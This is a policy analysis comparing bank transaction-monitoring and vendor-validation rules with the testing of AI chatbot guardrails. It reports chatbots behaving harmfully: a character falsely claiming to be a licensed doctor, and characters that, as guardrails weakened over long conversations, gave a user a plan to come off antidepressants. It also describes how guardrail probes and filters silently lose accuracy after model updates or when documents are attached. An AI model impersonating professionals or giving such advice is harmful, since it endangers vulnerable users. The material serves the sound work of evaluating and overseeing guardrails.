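New York's financial supervisor, DFS, set its requirements in a binding regulation, Part 504, and made senior people certify compliance. *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* opens by referring to a number of recent investigations into institutions' compliance. Part 504 took effect in January 2017, and the first certificates were due in April 2018.

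New York's Part 504 regulation covers transaction monitoring and sanctions screening. ACAMS Today's *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (2021) says the regulation also addresses model validation, vendor selection, data, funding and staff qualifications. By April 15 each year, the board or one or more senior officers must certify that they have taken all necessary steps to confirm that the institution's programme complies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Regulation Addressing Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Requirements* (2016) explains that they must also certify that they have reviewed the necessary documents, including any from outside vendors.

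DFS softened the rule before adopting it. According to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016), the final rule requires a monitoring programme to be "reasonably designed" to detect suspicious activity, and to have the listed features only where they apply. A bank that certifies compliance is therefore not promising that its software catches any particular share of launderers.

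Requiring a signature makes individuals personally answerable for a bad product. KPMG's *Roadmap to certification* (2017) warned that signatories face significant risk if they rely on a faulty system or a faulty assessment of one. This gives them a reason to ask hard questions, but also to collect reassuring documents. The value of a signature as evidence depends on the testing behind it. A director who can't judge the software will probably rely on a consultant's report, and PwC's work for Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ showed how a client can get such a report softened.

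### The April 2026 guidance

On April 17, 2026, the three federal agencies replaced both the 2011 guidance and the 2021 statement. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), covers vendor products in three short paragraphs. Under it, banks should still validate these products, using their own staff or outsiders, and monitor whether they remain accurate and suitable. But the agencies accept that a bank might not receive the vendor's code, data or methodology.

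| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank should get from the vendor | Development evidence, test results and limitations | No specific list, but the bank should understand the model's design, data and performance |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set schedule |
| Plan for losing the vendor | Expected | Not mentioned |
| Fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them | Not expressly excluded | Excluded |
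| Banks covered | No general size limit, though the FDIC used $1 billion in assets | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Departing from the guidance | Not binding, but tied to supervisory expectations | Brings no supervisory criticism by itself |

The last row matters most. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they leave open the possibility of action if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner can still object to a serious failure, but has less basis for objecting when a bank simply hasn't tested what it bought.

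The narrower definition could also exclude much anti-money-laundering software. A product that flags several cash deposits just below the reporting limit applies a fixed rule, so it probably isn't a model under the new guidance. TD Bank's ready-made rules might not have counted as models either. The size limit has a similar effect, because smaller banks are probably more likely to buy their systems than to build them.

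The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to use their general risk management for such systems. Other kinds of AI remain in scope, so a conventional classifier that filters a bank chatbot's answers could be covered even though the chatbot isn't. Some guardrails, including Llama Guard, are themselves generative language models and might also be excluded. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

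### FinCEN's definition of "effective"

The model guidance covers the software, while FinCEN's April 2026 proposal covers the whole anti-money-laundering programme that the software belongs to, including policies, staff training and testing. The proposal's stated aim is to judge programmes by their effectiveness instead of technical compliance.

FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) would treat a programme as effective if the bank had properly established and maintained it. The bank would need risk-based policies and controls, independent testing, a compliance officer in the United States and ongoing staff training to establish a programme, and would have to carry it out "in all material respects" to maintain it.

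This definition of effectiveness doesn't require a measured result. In an earlier consultation, FinCEN had considered requiring an effective programme to provide highly useful information to the authorities. In the new proposal, usefulness isn't part of the test for an effective programme, but FinCEN's director would weigh it when deciding whether to act against a bank. FinCEN reasons, correctly, that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, but a standard could measure results without requiring banks to catch every one.

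When supervisors can act depends on whether the bank has failed in establishing its programme or in maintaining it. They can act as before if the design is inadequate. But if the design is sound and the bank carries it out badly, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies could take significant action under the programme rule only over a "significant or systemic" failure.

If a bank's risk assessment ignores a new payment service, that would be a failure of design. If its policies cover the service but nobody connects the monitoring software to it, that would be a failure to carry out the programme. FinCEN gives the example of software that doesn't capture material volumes or types of transactions, so a gap as large as TD Bank's would presumably still qualify. It is less clear what would happen to a bank whose software monitors every payment but catches half as many suspicious patterns as a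 competitor's product, because the bank might have a sensible policy and follow it faithfully.

FinCEN also wants to stop examiners and auditors from substituting their "subjective judgment" for the bank's, and it wants independent testing to use objective criteria. An auditor would need more than a hunch to conclude that the software is poor. This could be an improvement if it leads auditors to plant known cases in the data and count how many the software finds. But checking whether the bank has a risk assessment and a signed validation report is also objective, and it takes much less work.

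The proposal has some safeguards against this. FinCEN says it doesn't want "paper programs", and a bank would fail the design requirement if it learned from testing that a new activity was high-risk but kept treating it as low-risk. Outside testers couldn't have a conflict of interest, such as having helped develop the bank's controls. However, federal banking agencies would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking a significant supervisory action, and consider its views.

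FinCEN doesn't appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), a page for a vendor-sponsored seminar, described the rule as still pending in September. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a review from late October, reports a matching proposal from the Federal Reserve in July but no final rule. The FDIC's November 17 announcement (2026) concerns a separate FinCEN proposal on customer checks. The final rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues it, according to Debevoise's *From Check-the-Box to Effectiveness* (2026), so banks are unlikely to have to follow it before December 2027.

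### Less paperwork or weaker checks on vendors

The case for these changes begins with the time banks spend on low-risk activity. FinCEN (2026) argues that more flexibility would move programmes away from a "check-the-box" exercise and give law enforcement more useful information. The Dutch figures on rule-based reports give this some support.

Heavy validation requirements can also slow improvements. Launderers change their methods, and a bank that needs a long review before each adjustment will fall behind. FinCEN shares banks' concern that model guidance may be a poor fit for systems that detect money laundering. Lighter requirements could also help new vendors, because a bank may be reluctant to go through a long validation to try a young company's product.

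The old guidance didn't prevent serious failures either. It was in force for most of the time that TD Bank left whole categories of payments unmonitored. A supervisor who wants to keep the old requirements has to explain why they achieved so little at TD Bank.

But TD Bank, whose managers resisted monitoring rules that weren't strictly required, also shows the danger of relaxing them. At a bank like that, a compliance officer who wants to test a vendor's product, or to see tests the vendor refuses to share, needs to be able to say that examiners will ask for the results. Large banks can insist on evidence anyway, because vendors want their business, but small banks have much less bargaining power.

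McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* (2026) doubts that FinCEN's rule would change much in practice, because the rule removes no underlying duties and largely follows existing expectations. That seems plausible for independent testing, which would remain compulsory. The April guidance is the clearer loss for anyone who wants buyers to check vendors' claims, because it has already replaced a fairly specific list of things to ask for. The guidance would do less damage if supervisors ran their own tests, but neither it nor FinCEN's proposal requires them to.

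The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, evaluated the United States in December 2026. Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reports that the FATF and two other international bodies found the country to be falling short. This makes it harder to argue that American banks are simply overregulated, though a system can be both burdensome and ineffective. A finding about the whole country can't show whether weak checks on vendors contributed, or measure the effects of a rule that hasn't come into force.

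### Where each regime stands

The table shows the strongest proof that each regime calls for.

| Regime | Strongest proof | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 guidance and 2021 statement | Buyer's own validation | The vendor controls much of the information |
| New York's Part 504 | Buyer's own validation, with a senior officer's or board's certificate | The signatories may rely on other people's reports |
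| April 2026 guidance | Buyer's own validation | Skipping it brings no criticism by itself |
| FinCEN's proposal | Independent test of the programme | The tester needn't measure what the software misses |
| FCA's screening tests | Supervisor's test | The FCA doesn't publish results for each product |
| California's SB 1119 | Independent audit | The auditor can rely on the operator's own tests |

None of these regimes accepts the vendor's statement alone as proof, but in practice a regime can still end up relying on it. If a bank validates a product only by reading the vendor's test report, or an auditor only confirms that the bank has the report on file, then only the vendor has tested the product, even though several people have approved it.

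### What regulators of chatbots could demand

Chatbot regulators can easily get vendors' statements, and the FTC can act against a vendor whose claims lack evidence. Regulators will soon be able to require more under SB 1119. Its risk assessments are a form of validation by the buyer, though they sometimes rely only on public benchmarks, and independent audits will follow.

Staffing is a bigger problem than legal powers. Bank supervisors have examiners who inspect the same institutions year after year. California's Attorney General is mainly a prosecutor, and Colorado plans no extra staff for its chatbot law. Such offices can notice a missing document much more easily than a weak test.

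Regulators can test a public chatbot without the company's help, though, because anybody can open an account and send it messages. The FCA needs a bank's cooperation to run names through its screening system. A regulator could ask clinicians to write 500 messages from imaginary users at risk of suicide and 500 harmless messages on similar subjects, then send them all to 20 chatbots. Reading the 20,000 replies at two minutes each would take about 670 hours, or four months of one person's work. If a chatbot responded properly to 80% of the risky messages, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, which is easily small enough to distinguish a chatbot that responds properly to 95% of them from one that responds properly to only 60%.

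The regulator would have to keep its messages fresh and secret, and make its accounts look ordinary so that companies couldn't give them special treatment. Testing for harms that build up over weeks, such as emotional dependence, would take far more work. An outside test also measures the whole chatbot, so the regulator can't tell whether a good answer is due to the filter or the underlying model, and the result is little help in choosing which vendor's product to buy. To test the filter itself, the regulator would need the deployer to run the messages through it separately, at the filter's normal settings, and hand over the results.

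Even then, the regulator wouldn't know how many real users in danger the filter had missed, because the deployer holds their conversations.

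## How far the banking evidence applies to AI guardrails

Some authorities have already tested chatbots by opening an account. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters. A state investigator had created an account, searched for "psychiatry" and found a character that claimed to be a doctor licensed in Pennsylvania, according to Fortune (2026). The investigator told the character about feeling sad and empty, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026), and the conversation became part of the lawsuit.

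An outsider who wanted to test a bank's transaction monitoring in this way would have to launder money. Even then, the tester wouldn't see the result, because banks keep their reports secret. This difference between the two markets favours AI guardrails, but several others count against them.

### Cheap tests from outside

Private organizations, not just regulators, can run such tests. Contractors for Meta reportedly used fake teenage accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*). Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, and found that most of its safeguards failed (Chatterjee, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*). Tech Times UK reported that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended how it links parents' and teenagers' accounts. An outside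 tester can see that no alert reached a parent, but can't easily tell whether the filter or the account link was at fault.

Public authorities don't always publish what buyers need, though. The Dutch data protection authority examined nine of the most popular chatbot apps and warned that chatbots sometimes give harmful advice, but it didn't name the apps, according to IO+'s *AI chatbots jeopardize human connection* (2025). The FCA also didn't name the screening products in its tests of banks.

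The cheapest tests use a single message, but some failures appear only later in a conversation. Consumer Federation of America (2026), a campaign group, reported that guardrails weakened over longer conversations. Two of the chatbot characters it tested eventually supported a user who wanted to come off antidepressants and gave the user a plan for reducing the dose. A regulator that sent each character one message could easily have missed this.

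### Users notice refusals

A bank customer generally doesn't learn that the bank has filed a suspicious activity report, but a chatbot user notices a refusal immediately, which puts pressure on vendors to limit false alarms. Berlin and Swanda (2026) write in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that customers disable a moderation system that blocks too many legitimate conversations. They give no figures, but they work at Cisco AI Defense, which sells guardrails, so they have probably seen this happen.

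The same pressure can make misses more common. On social media content, the 19 guardrails that Kang and colleagues tested had an average precision of 70% and an average recall of 48%, so on average they missed more than half of the harmful items. This would fit with vendors hearing about false alarms but rarely about misses, though gaps in the guardrails' training could also explain it.

### No official list of harmful messages

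The government publishes the names of sanctioned parties, so people who test sanctions screening know which names it should flag. People who test guardrails have to decide for themselves what should be flagged, and they often disagree. Hu points out that the seven public datasets in the *Safety-Flag* test encode different notions of unsafe content.

*WildGuardMix* is one of the standard datasets for training and testing guardrails. When new annotators relabelled some of its prompts, *Paved with True Intents* (2026) found that they agreed with the original labels on 72.5%. They judged 15.2% of the prompts harmful that the dataset called safe, and 12.3% safe that it called harmful. A filter that matched the new annotators every time would therefore score only 72.5% against the original labels. (The comparison may overstate the disagreement a little, because it counted "uncertain" answers as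 if the annotators had been sure.)

Some kinds of harm are much easier to define than others. Berlin and Swanda compared labels based on several companies' published definitions, labels based on their own more detailed rules, and labels from human annotators. For hate speech, any two sets of labels differed on 3 to 20 conversations in 1,000. For non-violent crime, which covers everything from copyright infringement to making drugs, the definitions differed on 209 to 587. A buyer can therefore rely more on published tests of hate speech filters than on published tests of filters for non-violent crime.

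Suicide is the most important case for chatbot laws, and the evidence on it conflicts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers about mental health. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the disagreement came from coherent but different views, for example on whether to put safety or keeping the user engaged first, rather than from carelessness.

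In contrast, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found agreement of 0.77 among clinicians who rated 90 simulated conversations, and 0.81 between an automated judge and the clinicians' consensus. The two studies use different statistics, but that alone can't explain such a large gap between their results. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians trained together and filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. They also all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test.

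Narrow questions like these make consistent scores possible, but they move the disagreement to an earlier stage, deciding which items go on the form. Clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations with teenagers, had two training sessions and still found it difficult to agree on the right balance between approaches to safety. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), two clinicians who rated the same exchange agreed slightly less with each other (a correlation of 0.41) than a clinician did with an automated judge (0.49). That makes automated scoring look usable, though both correlations were low.

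*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between annotators: misunderstanding of the task, vague rules, and different values. Better training helps with misunderstandings and clearer wording helps with vague rules, but when values differ, somebody has to choose between them, as the government has already done for sanctions.

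A regulator could do something similar for chatbots by publishing very detailed rules. Berlin and Swanda's rules for harassment alone run to more than 300 lines and settle questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's work counts. The human annotators struggled to apply rules this long. Three of them failed to agree unanimously on 301 of every 1,000 conversations about non-violent crime, compared with 84 for three language models that read the same document. (Models can agree with each other and still be wrong.)

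Guardrails are therefore harder to test than sanctions screening, but easier to test than transaction monitoring. Two people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful, but both can read it, whereas a bank often never finds out whether a customer was laundering money.

### A new model can change what the guardrail does

A bank's test results also go out of date, for example when the sanctions list changes. A guardrail's test results can go out of date just because the main model is upgraded. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are small classifiers run on a model's internal activity. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced only the underlying model.

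In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when a raw model was replaced with its chat version. Most deployers face a smaller change than that replacement. The table shows the four cases closest to an ordinary upgrade, in which one chat model replaced an earlier one.

| Upgrade | False alarms after the upgrade (before = 1) | Harmful prompts caught before | Harmful prompts caught after |
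|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0 | 74% | 70% |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 | 73% | 74% |

Two of the four upgrades made little difference. The Mistral upgrade halved the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught, and the only sign the deployer would have seen was fewer complaints about false alarms.

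The probes still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, but their scores had shifted relative to the threshold. In the first set of updates, Shire and Kim could restore the intended false-alarm rate by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts. In an earlier simulation, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added a little artificial noise to a model's internal representations, and a classifier that read them became no better than chance. They warned that real updates might behave differently, and Shire and Kim's results suggest that they do.

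Most guardrails on the market classify text, so the results for probes don't apply to them directly. But *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that the reliability of text guardrails also varied with the model that wrote the answer. Guardrails trained on several models' answers handled this variation better than those trained on one model's.

Adding a document search to a chatbot can also change a guardrail's verdicts. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed the verdict on 11% of requests on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. With harmless requests, most of the changes corrected wrong verdicts. The extra text seems to make guardrails more likely to judge any request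 safe, so a deployer that passes such documents to its filter may get fewer false alarms and more misses, much as if it had raised the threshold.

A better average score after a guardrail upgrade can hide a worse score in one category. Llama Guard 4 had a slightly better average than Llama Guard 3 on Kang and colleagues' Instagram items, but its F1 score for hate speech was 73%, down from 78%.

### Small deployers and bundled filters

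Even banks with compliance departments didn't always know what their screening software missed, and a small company with a chatbot may have nobody whose job is to check. Sahoo and colleagues write that testing on labelled examples after each model update is uncommon, but give no survey data.

However, detecting a change is much easier than measuring a filter's true miss rate. A deployer could save 1,000 harmless messages and 50 harmful ones and run them through the filter every week. If the filter deteriorated as much as the probe did after the Mistral upgrade, it would catch about 18 of the harmful messages instead of about 37. Even a very small company could notice that drop without the vendor revealing any scores. The company would learn only that the filter had changed, not how many harmful messages from real users it misses.

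Many companies may never choose a filter. There seem to be no good public figures on which guardrails deployers run, but Microsoft's filters are on by default for most of the OpenAI models it hosts, and security companies have been adding guardrails to their suites. In the earlier invented example, a buyer preferred Vendor B's better filter once the expected penalty reached about $233 a miss. If Vendor A's weaker filter came free with a cloud service, B's would cost $120,000 more than A's and prevent 300 more misses, so the buyer would prefer B's only once the expected penalty reached $400 a miss.

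A filter bundled by default protects the users of companies that would otherwise have no filter, and a cloud provider can afford far more testing than its smallest customers can. But a provider has less reason to improve the filter if it gets customers regardless of the filter's quality.

Better small models could offset some of this. Berlin and Swanda found that GPT-5.4 Mini applied their long rules almost as consistently as the full-sized GPT-5.4, and an open model with 20 billion parameters did nearly as well on most measures. The smaller GPT-5.4 Nano was much less consistent, so a model can still be too small. At a penalty of $200 a miss, the buyer would choose Vendor B over A's free filter if cheaper models let B halve its price to $60,000.

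### Which banking findings carry over

Findings about banking are more likely to apply to guardrails if they depend on incentives or undetected misses, which both markets share, than if they depend on the details of names, payments or police work.

| Finding | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firms run software without knowing what it misses | It should | Ordinary use reveals few misses in either market |
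| The same product gives different results at different firms | It should | Guardrails also depend on the buyer's settings, and on the model and documents around them |
| Reviewers soften reports for the firms that pay them | It should | The pressure comes from the payment, and similar evidence exists for pollution and vehicle tests |
| Penalties fall on the firm that uses the software | It should | Chatbot laws also put the duty on the operator |
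| Heavy penalties lead to too many flags | It might | Users push back against refusals, but not against extra alerts to the police |
| Tests by supervisors improve the software | It might | Chatbots are easier to test, but people disagree about the right answers and the results age quickly |
| Firms that outsource maintenance miss more | It might | A small deployer could do even worse by itself |
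| Detection rates from sanctions tests | They shouldn't | Matching a name is a different task from judging a conversation |
| Numbers of alerts per report or police inquiry | They shouldn't | They depend on how analysts and investigators work |
| Replacing a system takes years | It probably shouldn't | A deployer can add an outside filter without retraining its model |

The evidence on heavy penalties could improve once California starts publishing companies' crisis referral numbers, after the first reports in July 2027. If referrals jumped after a large penalty while companies' users stayed much the same, this would look a lot like defensive reporting by banks. The totals alone wouldn't be enough to show this, since a better filter would also increase referrals by finding more people in danger.

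Repeat tests with a comparison group could show whether the FCA's programme improved banks' software. They would also work for chatbots, as long as the regulator scored both rounds by the same written rules. The comparison group would matter even more for chatbots, because model upgrades could change the results even if no company had responded to the first test.

The Finnish finding about outsourcing is the hardest to apply to guardrails, because the comparison didn't account for the firms' size. A fair test would compare companies with similar staff and users, some relying on a cloud provider's default filter and others configuring their own.
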